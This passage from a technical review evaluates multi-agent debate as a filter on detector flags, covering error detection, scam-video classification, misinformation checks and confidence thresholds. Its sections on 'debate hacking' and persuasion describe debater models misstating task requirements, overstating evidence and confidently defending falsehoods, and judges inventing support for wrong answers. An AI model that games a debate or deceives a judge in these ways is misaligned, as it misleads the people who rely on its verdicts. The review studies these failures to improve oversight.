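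Some of that gain may come from answering a second time rather than from the discussion, because the main comparison had no control in which the copies reconsidered alone. A smaller follow-up with reasoning models included that control, and debate led to more correct answers than reconsidering alone. Copies of one model can therefore correct one another, but their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

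Mixed teams are better than same-model teams at correcting a wrong initial majority. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested 23 open models, most of them small. Mixed teams overturned 63.7% of the wrong majorities they began with, compared with 42.9% for same-model teams. But discussion added nothing to the benefit of mixing models. A vote over nine separate answers from each mixed team's three models scored 89.4%, while debate, which used a similar amount of generated text, scored 88.4%.

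In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), mixed panels of small models mostly scored between the best and worst same-model panels, so a designer who already knows which model is best may gain little by adding others.

A mixed panel can also sound more independent than it is. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had pairs of models discuss political and social questions. When told to challenge each other, models from different families described themselves as leaning towards disagreement in 43.7% of replies, against 12.0% for copies of one model. Yet across all panels, models kept their original answer in 92% to 97% of cases. These questions have no right answer, so keeping a position was not a mistake, but the result shows that frequent objections in a transcript do not necessarily mean that any model reconsidered.

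None of these experiments filtered a detector's flags, and most let every participant change sides. In a filter, the advocate and the skeptic have fixed positions, so conformity between them matters less, and errors shared by the detector and the judge matter most.

### What new evidence adds

A checker that shares the detector's model can still be useful if it finds new information. According to *VeriHarness* (2026), it can do this by concentrating on one claim, looking up a particular source, or redoing a calculation. The detector had the same tools, but nothing prompted it to use them on that claim.

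Working through the problem again is not enough to catch an error. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, asked six models to check answers to questions about medical images. The models accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers. Each model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high if it had produced the answer itself. When the models solved the problem without seeing the proposed answer, they made the same error or a compatible one 79% of the time. Such repeated errors may also explain why misread contract clauses survived a debate in which every role could consult the contract.

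Jin and colleagues had more success with a narrower question. They reduced each dispute to one visible difference between the proposed answer and a rival. A fresh copy of the same model then reported what the image showed, without seeing either answer, and that observation settled the dispute. The procedure withdrew 23.9% of the wrongly accepted answers and 12.1% of the rightly accepted ones. This was better than chance, but still a weak filter. By these figures, the share of accepted answers that were correct rose from about 43% to 46%.

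Comparison with an outside source can help much more. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted 346 false numbers in financial analyses that a chain of four agents was writing. Five models, asked to look for errors without access to the companies' filings, found between 51% and 87% of the false numbers at the first stage. They missed many wrong but plausible dollar amounts. An ordinary program then compared the numbers with reference data after each agent finished. Only 16.2% of the false numbers reached the final report, versus 60.7% without checks. One of the program's 266 interventions rejected a correct number.

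The program had exact reference figures, which most detection tasks lack, so this is close to a best case. When the same program ran only at the end, 58.4% of the false numbers remained, because the agents had already turned many of them into percentages and prose.

Some designs give each checker its own source. In Dong, Yao and Dong's *MAVERICK* (2026), three agents with different evidence and standards must all agree before the system accepts an academic reference as genuine, and ambiguous cases go to a person. If each agent wrongly accepts a fabricated reference with probability p, and their errors are independent, all three do so with probability p³. *MAVERICK* puts this probability at no more than 0.0024%, which implies that p is at most about 2.9%.

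That figure depends mostly on the assumption that the agents' errors are independent. Two agents that are each wrong on 2.9% of fabricated references would both be wrong on 0.08% of them if their errors were independent, but on about 1.5% if their errors were correlated with φ = 0.5. Using separate sources makes a low φ more likely but doesn't guarantee it, since two databases can contain the same bad entry. In the test, none of 1,280 fabricated references got through. That is a good result, but a true miss rate as high as 0.23%, about a hundred times the predicted rate, could also have produced it.

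## Error detection and scams: when argument misleads the judge

A debater defending one side may persuade the judge to abandon a correct verdict that it would have reached on its own. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* Their main task was similar to checking flags, because the models had to decide whether another model's response contained an error.

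The responses came from ReaLMistake, a benchmark in which people had labelled the errors. It covers three tasks: writing a mathematics problem that meets a list of requirements, checking a sentence against evidence, and saying whether a question can be answered. About 62% of the 420 GPT-4 responses contain an error. In the competitive version of the debate, an advocate argues that the response is wrong, a skeptic argues that it is right, and both try to persuade the judge.

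### Debate hacking

Chen and colleagues call it "debate hacking" when debaters pursue the goal set by the rules at the expense of the truth. In competitive debates, some debaters misstated what the task required, and some made claims far stronger than their evidence, with phrases such as "fundamentally flawed". The term also applies when models in a debate that aims at consensus echo each other and drop useful disagreements.

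The paper explains the competitive case with a result from game theory. A debater's reward depends only on the verdict, not on the claims it makes. The debaters can therefore settle into a "babbling" equilibrium, in which what they say is unrelated to the truth. A perfect judge would then ignore them and do as well as it would without a debate. So the competitive incentive alone does not guarantee that debate helps the judge, although earlier experiments show that debaters can be informative in practice.

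The theory does not explain why debate made the judges worse, because hearing arguments can't make a perfect judge less accurate. Real judges have to be gullible for debate to make them worse. The paper also ranks collaborative debate above competitive debate, but part of this ranking follows from its definitions, which assume the worst equilibrium for competitive debate and the best one for collaborative debate.

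### The collaborative protocol

The proposed alternative, ColMAD, starts by asking two models for separate verdicts. If they agree, the verdict stands without a debate. If they disagree, each defends its position, but the instructions tell both to look for the truth together. In each turn, a debater has to:

- name two to four checks that would settle the dispute, and apply them to both sides
- support its claims with quotations, which a program compares with the source text
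- state the opponent's best correct point, and accept it or explain its limits
- name one way its own argument could fail, and give a confidence

The judge then reads the transcript and decides. Chen and colleagues compared this collaborative protocol with single models, competitive debate and consensus debate. They used the F2 score, 5PR / (4P + R), which favours recall R over precision P. Collaborative debate scored 86.3 and competitive debate 56.4 with GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B as debaters and GPT-4o mini as judge. GPT-4o mini alone scored 82.2. Over ten runs, the collaborative protocol beat the better single model by 2.6 points.

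F2 is a poor measure of a filter, though, because it hardly penalises false positives. The paper also gives F1 scores, and the two scores together determine precision (P) and recall (R), since 1/P + 1/R = 2/F1 and 1/P + 4/R = 5/F2. The counts below follow from the published scores.

| System | Errors caught (of 259) | False positives | Precision | Recall | Average F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini alone | 228 | 121 | 65% | 88% | 82.2 |
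| Competitive debate | 141 | 63 | 69% | 54% | 56.4 |
| Consensus debate | 239 | 130 | 65% | 92% | 85.0 |
| Collaborative debate | 245 | 138 | 64% | 95% | 86.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 190 | 51 | 79% | 73% | 74.1 |
| Flagging every response | 259 | about 160 | 62% | 100% | about 89 |

A program that flagged every response would have a higher average F2 than any debate in the study. Compared with GPT-4o mini alone, the collaborative protocol caught 17 more errors and raised 17 more false alarms. Its sensitivity, the d′ of the previous section, is about 0.5, the same as for the single model. Competitive debate has a d′ of about 0.4, and DeepSeek-R1 alone about 1.1. The two kinds of debate therefore differ mainly in how readily the judge flags a response.

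Competitive debate removed false positives but also dismissed too many real errors. It produced about half as many false positives as GPT-4o mini alone but caught 38% fewer errors, so the odds that a flag is right rose by a factor of only about 1.2. When GPT-4o mini debated DeepSeek-R1 under competitive rules, the judge upheld only 56 of the 259 errors.

The collaborative protocol was less sensitive to the change of judge. Its average F2 stayed at 86.2 when Llama became the judge, while that of competitive debate rose from 56.4 to 80.2.

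It is less clear which part of the protocol provides this stability. Removing the quotation check, the stated confidence and the self-criticism together lowered the average F2 by only 0.6 points. Skipping the debate when the models agree also helped competitive debate, but it still scored below collaborative debate. Using different models mattered too, since collaborative debate with GPT-4o mini on both sides scored 80.9, slightly below GPT-4o mini alone.

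### A critic that may agree

If the second debater can choose its side, it doesn't have to argue for something it thinks is false. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this arrangement in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A proposer solves a problem and defends its solution. A critic reads the solution and decides whether to agree. A weaker model from the same or a closely related family then judges whether the solution is correct. If we treat the solution as a flag, the proposer is the advocate, and the critic is a skeptic that may concede from the start.

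In the baseline, the judge heard only the proposer. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where a model must infer a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new grid. Debate clearly helped in three of the five pairings.

| Debater and judge | Task | Wrong solutions accepted, share of all verdicts | Correct solutions rejected, share of all verdicts | Judge did its own checking |
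|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 16.0% → 8.7% | 3.5% → 3.4% | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 18.3% → 8.3% | 0.8% → 0.0% | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 27.7% → 18.5% | 2.5% → 0.8% | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 13.5% → 13.5% | 4.6% → 3.4% | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 13.3% → 14.9% | 10.3% → 7.5% | 67% → 53% |

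Each arrow shows the change from one-sided argument to debate. The last column covers a reviewed sample of verdicts that turned out to be right. About 26% of the solutions in the first row were wrong, which implies that the judge accepted roughly 61% of the wrong solutions after a one-sided argument and 33% after a debate. The share of accepted solutions that were correct rose from about 81% to 89%, and the judge accepted almost as many correct solutions as before. This is a much better tradeoff than competitive debate produced on ReaLMistake.

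Elasky and colleagues found two differences between the three pairings where debate helped and the two where it did not. The critic was better than the judge alone at telling right solutions from wrong ones only in the pairings where debate helped. In the other two, the judges also did less checking of their own once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise its objection as an opinion. Because there were only five pairings and the two differences always appeared together, the study can't show which matters more.

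The critic's first statement produced nearly all of the benefit. In the three successful pairings, adding rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged.

These results are more favourable than Elasky and Nakasako's earlier ones, in which debate sometimes led the judge to endorse more wrong solutions. On one set of programming tasks, the false-positive rate was 90% with debate and 30% when the judge saw only the answers. The new paper attributes the earlier results to flaws in the benchmark. A review found problems in 646 of its 1,140 tasks, mostly ambiguous instructions and faulty tests, so judges were often marked wrong for accepting code that did what the instructions asked.

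### Why judges accepted wrong solutions

On the puzzles, 89% to 100% of the judges' false positives occurred because the judge adopted the proposer's rule and repeated the proposer's examples without checking the rule against the test grid. Elasky and colleagues call this frame inheritance. The judge may appear to check carefully while checking only what the proposer selected.

In one puzzle, the proposer claimed that the answer consisted of four quadrants, made from copies and mirror images of the input. The proposed grid was wrong in 165 cells. After the one-sided argument, the judge rechecked rows that the proposer had checked, found that they matched, and accepted the solution. One training example contradicts the quadrant rule, but the judge never tested the rule on it.

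In the debate on the same puzzle, the critic objected to the repeated copies of the input and then dropped the point. But the objection had given the judge something specific to test. The judge found that each training example contained the input only once, and rejected the solution.

Critics, too, can accept the proposer's account of the problem, as they did in at least 85% of the reviewed cases where they wrongly agreed with a solution. A weak judge can also ignore a good objection. One critic pointed out that a program failed when its input was zero. The gpt-oss judge replied with a table that listed zero as a special case the program handled, although the code contained no such case, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

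Critics invented objections more often for code than for puzzles, rejecting correct solutions in 3.0% to 10.7% of code debates and at most 1.7% of puzzle debates. Elasky and colleagues suggest that it is easy to make a false account of what a program does plausible if the judge can't run the program. Claude Opus classified the transcripts used for the frame inheritance figures, and no person has checked a sample of its labels.

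### When a confident falsehood wins

In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) tried to measure persuasion directly. They took questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, such as whether sharks can get cancer. One model instance explained the correct answer neutrally. Another, told to admit no doubt, defended a false answer with confidence and emotion. A third chose between them and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. All three instances in each debate used the same open model, and the experiment covered five such models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

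The persuasion override rate is the share of questions on which the judge picks the falsehood. A second version weights each verdict by the judge's confidence cᵢ:

weighted rate = (sum of cᵢ over wrong verdicts) / (sum of cᵢ over all verdicts)

Suppose a judge gets three of ten questions wrong, with a confidence of 0.9 in each wrong verdict and 0.5 in each right one. The plain error rate is 30%, but the error rate weighted by confidence is 2.7 / 6.2, or 44%. A weighted rate above the plain one means the judge is more confident when it is wrong, which makes a confidence threshold useless or harmful.

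Agarwal and Khanna plot the weighted rate by model, topic and argument length but give no overall percentage. For most models, the rate was lowest when each side had 90 to 120 words. With longer arguments, it rose again for Mistral 7B but stayed fairly low for Phi-4 14B.

The experiment shows that small models can side confidently with a falsehood, but it doesn't show how often persuasion was the reason. It did not test the judge without the arguments, so some of the errors may be misconceptions the judge already held. The sides were also unequal, since only the side arguing for the falsehood had instructions to persuade.

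### ScamCourt: what a verified quotation proves

True statements about a video can mislead a scam detector. Scam videos promise rewards and ask viewers to click a link, but so do ordinary promotions, and a video warning about a scam may repeat the scammer's promises. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Risk Cues*, collected 6,614 scam and non-scam YouTube videos and built a mock trial called ScamCourt to tell them apart.

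The prosecution is the advocate, arguing that a video is a scam, and the defense is the skeptic. Each makes an opening statement and one rebuttal, citing the title, description, speech transcript or numbered frames. A program then marks each citation as verified or unverified, and the judge reads the marked debate transcript and the original material.

A text citation is "verified" if the quoted words appear in one unbroken stretch of the named source, but a frame citation is "verified" as long as a frame with that number exists. A debater could cite a real frame and describe something it doesn't show, and the citation would still pass.

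Even an accurate quotation can support either side. In one video, a speaker asks viewers to like, subscribe and comment for a chance to win a $50 gift card. The prosecution called this a reward scam. The defense cited the same sentence and frame to argue that the speaker asked for no payment or personal data. All 13 citations in the hearing passed the check, and the judge correctly ruled that the video was an ordinary promotion.

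In a second video, the defense quoted the title, "Is Bitconnect a scam?", as evidence that the speaker was investigating the scheme. The prosecution quoted the description, which invited viewers to join through the speaker's link, and cited a screen promising daily profits. All 12 citations were genuine. The video was a scam, and GPT-6.1-sol and a large Qwen model both missed it without a debate. As with verbatim quotes from contracts, checking that citations are genuine can catch invented evidence but can't settle how to interpret real evidence.

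Wang and colleagues trained the debaters to argue both sides and trained the judge on the resulting debates. They tested the system on 436 scam videos and 888 harmless ones, 543 of which had features that could make them look like scams. These are the look-alikes in the table.

| Model and method | False-positive rate | False-positive rate on look-alikes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
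| Qwen3-VL 8B, untrained | 21.8% | 34.8% | 67.1% | 90.8% |
| With untrained debate | 24.5% | 39.6% | 64.8% | 92.0% |
| Trained on labelled videos | 4.6% | 7.6% | 90.3% | 87.4% |
| ScamCourt | 2.7% | 4.4% | 93.9% | 85.3% |
| GLM-4.1V 9B, untrained | 11.4% | 18.4% | 76.2% | 74.1% |
| With untrained debate | 20.6% | 30.0% | 65.3% | 78.9% |
| Trained on labelled videos | 3.6% | 5.9% | 92.1% | 85.8% |
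| ScamCourt | 3.4% | 5.2% | 92.9% | 89.9% |

Ordinary training accounts for most of the improvement. Compared with ordinary training alone, ScamCourt removed about 17 more false positives for Qwen but missed about 9 more real scams. For GLM, it removed only about 2 more false positives but caught about 18 more scams. The live debate helped less than one might expect for a judge trained on debates. Qwen's debate-trained judge wrongly flagged 6.1% of look-alikes without the live debate and 4.4% with it, a difference of about nine videos. Overall accuracy was almost the same.

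Debate without training raised the false-positive rate of both small models and five of the six larger ones. The rate fell only for GPT-6.1-sol, from 12.6% to 11.6%.

ScamCourt also measures how often an argument overturns a correct verdict. Its "misled rate" counts only videos that the judge classified correctly before it received the argument, which avoids the main weakness of the persuasion override rate. A single misleading argument, written by GPT-5.5 and based on genuine evidence, misled untrained GLM on 57.6% of these videos, the version trained on labelled videos on 12.2%, and ScamCourt's version on 4.4%. For Qwen, training on labelled videos improved accuracy but raised the misled rate from 8.5% to 12.9%, while ScamCourt reduced it to 2.2%.

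When the judge heard both sides, ScamCourt's misled rate fell to 0.2% with either model. This is close to a best case, because GPT-5.5 had the correct labels when it wrote the arguments and ScamCourt had trained on arguments from the same source. The misled rate for Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 0.8% to 1.6% when it heard both sides.

### ARBITRA: arguments against a single check

A single checking call avoids the risk that one debater will outtalk the other, but it can lose real findings in a different way. *ARBITRA* (Jin and Shin, 2026) compared the two approaches on reports about cyberattacks, where the task is to list the attackers' methods using a public catalogue called MITRE ATT&CK.

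Three models read each report and propose methods. The system accepts any method that all three propose. For each of the others, the models write arguments for and against the claim that the method is present in the report, and they may attack one another's arguments. A coordinating model gives each argument a starting strength between 0 and 1, and a fixed formula combines these strengths. The claim starts at 0.5, and the system upholds it if its final strength reaches 0.5, so in effect the supporting arguments have to be at least as strong as the attacks.

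In one report, a model wrongly argued that there was no evidence of a technique for loading malicious code through legitimate programs. Another model attacked that argument, and the claim finished with a strength of 0.91. The evidence was spread over several paragraphs, so a single reader could easily miss it.

To isolate the effect of the arguments, Jin and Shin kept the proposals fixed and replaced the discussion with one call to a verifier.

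| Proposing models and test set | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, 31 reports (TRAM2) | Arguments | 0.722 | 0.635 | 0.649 |
| | Single call to GPT-4o mini | 0.714 | 0.460 | 0.540 |
| Trained, 34 reports (AnnoCTR) | Arguments | 0.593 | 0.477 | 0.516 |
| | Single call to GPT-4o mini | 0.521 | 0.481 | 0.478 |
| Untrained, 31 reports (TRAM2) | Arguments | 0.348 | 0.342 | 0.327 |
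| | Single call to GPT-4o mini | 0.338 | 0.379 | 0.337 |

On the first set of reports, both methods had about the same precision, but the single verifier dismissed many true findings that the debate kept. Using a different verifier didn't close the gap, and the best one, GPT-4.1-mini, reached an F1 of 0.573. On the second set, the two methods had nearly equal recall, and debate improved precision.

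Jin and Shin trained their models to justify each finding with evidence from the report, for example by quoting a phrase or ruling out a similar method. Without this training, having the models argue worked no better than a single check.

The discussion also used many more model calls than the single verifier. A fairer test would give the verifier several independent votes, or a lower threshold, since its main fault on the first set was dismissing too much.

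### When opposition informs the judge

An opponent is most useful when it finds something the judge would have missed alone. Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the larger model that was already playing the critic. The benefit of debate over one-sided argument then fell from 14.0 points to 3.3 on their main score, the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong solutions. With a simpler prompt, it fell to 1.9 points, which could be chance. The benefit shrank because the better judge found most of the wrong solutions without debate, not because the debate got worse.

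The judge also has to test an objection against material that neither side selected, such as another training example or the rest of a video's description. A skeptic can make this easier by stating an exact check that would prove its objection wrong. Letting the skeptic concede probably helps too, though no experiment here isolates that effect. Chen and colleagues changed several features of the debate at once, and Elasky and colleagues did not include a critic that had to disagree.

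Designers can check the first condition before they build a filter. Elasky and colleagues recommend comparing the critic's verdicts with those of the judge alone on a small labelled sample. If the critic is no better, they advise against using debate. The same sample can show whether the arguments help the judge separate true flags from false ones or only lead it to uphold more of both.

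## Misinformation detection: relying on the judge's stated confidence

A debate ends with a verdict and the judge's stated confidence in it, and the system needs a rule for how far to trust that confidence. *Fact or Fake?* (Sagar, Bennamoun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks posts pairing an image with a written claim, such as a genuine photograph with a false caption. The system adopts the judge's verdict only if the stated confidence is high enough.

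### A verdict with a fallback

The first stage acts as the detector. A language model that can read images gathers evidence about the text and the image separately, using tools such as web search and image analysis. It tries different sequences of tool calls and gives each sequence two scores between 0 and 1, one for how varied and coherent the search was and the other a model's rating of how reliable the evidence is. The search stops early if the product of the two scores exceeds a set threshold. The model then labels the text and the image separately as real or fake and passes its evidence to the next stage.

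The second stage is a debate:

1. The advocate tries to show that the post is false. The paper calls this role the "skeptic" because it doubts the post, but it argues for a flag of misinformation.
2. The skeptic (the paper's "supporter") tries to verify the post.
3. In each round, both sides choose one of four labels (real, fake text, fake image or both fake), state a confidence and cite evidence from the first stage. If a debater cites nothing new, the system multiplies its confidence by a factor below 1.
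4. The debate ends at the round limit, or earlier if the system is set to stop when the two sides agree.
5. The judge reads the transcript and returns a label and a confidence.
6. If the confidence reaches the threshold, the judge's label stands. Otherwise the system ignores the debate and combines the labels and confidences from the first stage.

The paper gives only symbols, not values, for the threshold, the round limit and the penalty for repeated evidence. It also doesn't report how often the judge's confidence fell short of the threshold, so the fallback may have decided many cases or almost none.

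The system's accuracy was 0.82 on MMFakeBench, which is mostly false captions and reused images, and 0.55 on DGM4, where many of the fakes are small edits to faces. Accuracy alone is misleading on MMFakeBench, because a deepfake detector that used only the image reached 0.79 with an average recall over the classes of only 0.53, close to the 0.50 expected from guessing. The full system's average recall was 0.81 on MMFakeBench and 0.61 on DGM4.

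No ablation removes the debate or the threshold. The only comparison adds a deepfake detector's verdict to the evidence, which lowered accuracy to 0.76 and 0.51. An ablation would be simple to run because the fallback is already a complete system. Scoring the first stage alone, the judge alone and the combination would show whether the debate helps and whether the threshold picks the right cases.

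In one case from the comparison, the deepfake detector confidently called a face-swapped image real. The system then cut its own image analysis short, both debaters cited the detector, and the judge ruled that the post was real. A threshold on the judge's confidence offers little protection against this kind of error, because a confident mistake in the shared evidence can make the judge confident too.

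### Deriving the threshold from costs

A designer can calculate the threshold instead of guessing it, provided that the judge is calibrated. Of the flags that a calibrated judge rates 70% likely to be real, 70% are real. Let p be the probability that a flag is real, C_FP the cost of upholding a false flag, and C_FN the cost of dismissing a real one. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected costs are:

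- upholding the flag: (1 − p) × C_FP
- dismissing the flag: p × C_FN

Upholding is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_FP is less than p × C_FN, which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose upheld flags go to human fact-checkers, and missing a false post is nine times as bad as wasting a checker's time. The threshold is then 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. Now suppose the system deletes flagged posts automatically, and deleting a genuine post is nine times as bad as leaving a false one online. The threshold is then 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9.

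If 100 flags each have a 30% chance of being correct and upheld flags go to fact-checkers, upholding them all gives a total loss of 70 and dismissing them all gives a loss of 270. If upheld flags lead to automatic deletion, the losses are 630 and 30. The system should therefore send these posts to fact-checkers but not delete them, even though the judge's confidence is the same in both cases.

### Confidence in a verdict is a different number

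The formula uses the probability that the flag is real, but judges usually state their confidence in their verdict. If the verdict is "uphold", that confidence is the probability that the flag is real. If it is "dismiss", the probability is 1 minus the confidence.

A judge that answers "dismiss, 80% confident" gives the flag a 0.2 probability of being real. With fact-checkers, the threshold is 0.1, so the system should uphold the flag despite the judge's verdict. If the judge answers "uphold, 80% confident", the probability is 0.8, which is below the 0.9 needed for deletion. A designer who set the confidence threshold at 0.1 and compared it directly with the judge's 80% would wrongly dismiss the flag in the first case.

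Sagar and colleagues apply one threshold to every label. If there were only two labels and the threshold were 0.9, the judge would decide when p was at least 0.9 or at most 0.1, and the fallback would decide everything in between. Using one threshold treats calling a real post fake and calling a fake post real as equally serious errors.

Having four labels widens the gap between the judge's confidence in its label and its confidence that the post is misinformation. For example, a judge might give "fake text" a 50% chance, "both fake" 40% and "real" 10%. Its confidence in the "fake text" label is then only 50%, but its confidence that the post is misinformation is 90%.

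The wording of the question also matters. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked judges for a true-or-false answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 in that answer. The prompt defined a score of 25 to 34 as weak evidence for the answer. But if the score is read as a probability, 30% confidence in one of two answers means 70% in the other, so the judge should have chosen the other answer. Asking for the probability that the flag is correct would avoid this ambiguity.

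The rule fails when the judge is overconfident, even if the designer converts the numbers correctly. Suppose the judge gives each flag in a group a 95% chance of being correct, but only 70% are. With automatic deletion, the formula leads to upholding these flags. For every 100 flags, that produces a loss of 30 × 9 = 270, almost four times the loss of 70 from dismissing them.

Extreme answers also make the choice of threshold matter less. If a judge only ever answers 0.95 or 0.05, thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 all produce the same decisions. The designer can change how heavily each kind of error counts, but the decisions will stay the same unless the threshold moves below 0.05 or above 0.95.

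### Evidence on stated confidence

The debaters' confidence is a poor guide to who is right. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They’ll Win*, ran 60 policy debates among ten models. After each of their three speeches, both sides privately stated their chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the average should be 50%, but it was 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the closing ones. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides put their final chance of winning at 75% or higher.

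Confidence also rose, from 64.1% to 75.2%, when a model debated a copy of itself and knew that its opponent was equally capable. Models told that the odds were exactly even started at 50.0% confidence on average but finished at 57.1%. Telling models to consider why their opponent might win limited the rise to about 3 points.

These debates had no correct answer, and newer models have replaced the ones that took part. The AI judges also disagreed about who had won, so the experiment can't show whether the more confident side is more often right. But it suggests that a judge should give little weight to a debater's high confidence. This matters for Sagar and colleagues' system because the judge's transcript includes both debaters' stated confidence. The penalty for repeated evidence lowers a debater's confidence only when that debater cites nothing new.

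Confidence may also be less informative for one role than for the other. In *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) studied debates about student essays, not flagged detections. An advocate argued that an essay met a grading criterion, and a skeptic argued that it fell short. The researchers measured confidence from the probabilities that GPT-4o mini assigned to the text it was writing, rather than from a number it stated. A second model rated the quality of each argument.

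On two sets of essays, the advocate's best confidence measure correlated with quality at 0.379 and 0.320, while the skeptic's correlated at only 0.208 and 0.196. All four figures are probably too high, because Keramati and colleagues report only the best of many measures for each role.

The gap between the roles partly reflects the kinds of mistakes they made. The advocate tended to overstate weak evidence, to varying degrees. The skeptic's most common failure was commenting on the placeholders that had replaced names in the essays, which its instructions prohibited. It either broke this rule or didn't, so its scores varied less and there was less variation for confidence to predict. The result may therefore not apply to a skeptic that checks flags, but it is still a reason to test the two roles separately before discarding low-confidence arguments.

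Combining the two debaters' confidences is another source of overconfidence. If two independent debaters each give the same answer with 80% confidence, each contributes odds of 4 to 1, and multiplying them gives 16 to 1, or 94%. But debaters who have read each other's reasoning aren't independent. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) tested 30 pairs of open models and used labelled cases to find how much to discount the combined evidence. Some discount was needed in 118 of 120 settings, and the median discount multiplied the logarithm of the combined odds by 0.65. In the example, this lowers the combined confidence from 94% to 86%, which is no longer enough to delete a post.

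The most recent evidence on judges is Hsiao's test, published in September 2026, in which judges decided whether a source supported a claim in 2,700 examples from nine collections. Hsiao sorted the answers by stated probability into equal-sized groups and measured the calibration error, which is the average gap between the stated probability and the share of claims that were supported. The table shows this error for the five newer models in the test, though these are no longer the latest models.

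| Judge | Plain prompt | Warning about overconfidence | Arguing both sides | Warning and arguing both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.8% | 10.6% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.7% | 7.1% | 11.6% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.1% | 4.2% | 7.9% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.2% | 7.5% | 10.2% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.1% | 11.9% | 15.3% | 11.2% |

The warning told the judge that it had been overconfident in the past and should look for reasons why it might be wrong. This reduced the error for every model. Having the judge argue both sides before answering made little difference on average, and adding this to the warning made both GPT models worse. The judge was arguing with itself in a single reply, so the result doesn't show what a debate between separate roles would do. But it doesn't support the idea that hearing both sides is enough to calibrate a judge.

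The warning also made the judges use more of the scale, which matters because a threshold can't separate flags that all receive the same number. Hsiao's prompt specifically cautioned the judges about the answer "False", describing them as especially overconfident when they gave it. If the flag is "this claim is unsupported", answering "False" upholds it, so this overconfidence would produce false positives.

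These errors are smaller than might be expected, given that even the same-model panel's most confident verdicts were often wrong. However, the average error can be small even when the error at the threshold is large.

### Choosing which flags to debate

Confidence can also help decide whether a flag needs a debate at all. Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026), in *iMAD*, a paper presented at the AAAI conference, measured the possible gain by comparing a single model with a three-agent debate on six sets of questions, using Gemini 2.0 Flash. The debate used about four to six times as much text. Depending on the set, it corrected 4.9% to 19.1% of the answers and turned 3.4% to 14.0% from right to wrong. It didn't change whether the remaining answers were right.

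Fan and colleagues found that a single model's stated confidence was a poor basis for deciding when to hold a debate, because wrong answers often came with high confidence. They compared their own method with DOWN, an existing method that starts a debate when confidence is below 0.8. In their method, the model answers, criticises its answer and states a confidence in each view. A small trained classifier then uses 41 features of the reply besides the confidence, such as hedging words, to decide whether to start a debate.

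| Questions | Single model | Debate on every question | Debate if confidence is below 0.8 | Debate if the classifier advises it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exams (MedQA) | 76.6% | 81.9% | 79.2% | 82.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 71.3% | 76.4% | 72.6% | 84.8% |
| Images and outside knowledge (OKVQA) | 88.3% | 89.8% | 88.1% | 90.3% |

The confidence rule gave about half the benefit of debate on the medical questions, a quarter on mathematics and none on OKVQA. On mathematics, the classifier did better than debating every question because it skipped most of the debates that would have overturned a correct answer. But on MMLU, a set of professional exam questions, it missed about half of the errors that a debate would have corrected.

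The comparison is somewhat unfair to the confidence rule because Fan and colleagues used the threshold that had worked best in the original work on DOWN, without adjusting it to their own model and questions. Adjusting it would have required labelled examples from each test, which they wanted to avoid. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against borrowing a threshold than against using confidence.

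*When in Doubt, Consult* (Alajmi and Pergola, 2025) did tune the threshold for its detector of sexist posts. A small model trained for the task decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a panel of larger models. The panel plays six characters, including a linguist, a lawyer and a victim of sexism, who discuss the post before a judge decides. On one test set, the panel raised the average F1 score for sexist and harmless posts from 0.899 to 0.921.

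With a simple prompt, the larger models scored between 0.61 and 0.64 on the same posts, so they would have been a poor replacement for the detector. The panel's instructions were much more detailed, however, and included definitions of sexism that greatly improved the characters' individual judgments. A single large model with those instructions might have done as well as the panel on the uncertain posts, but the main results don't include that comparison.

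When sorting sexist posts into 11 narrow types, the panel improved results for nine types but worsened them for two. For posts supporting the mistreatment of individual women, F1 fell from 0.41 to 0.19 with the panel that performed better overall, though there were only 21 such posts. Alajmi and Pergola suggest that the trained detector had learned the annotators' exact boundaries, while the panel introduced other interpretations.

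Any rule that lets high-confidence flags skip the debate leaves the detector's confident mistakes uncorrected. In the earlier example of 585 flags, 90 were real and 495 were false. If the detector was highly confident in 200 of the false ones and they skipped the debate, even a perfect debate on the rest could not raise precision above 90/290, or 31%.

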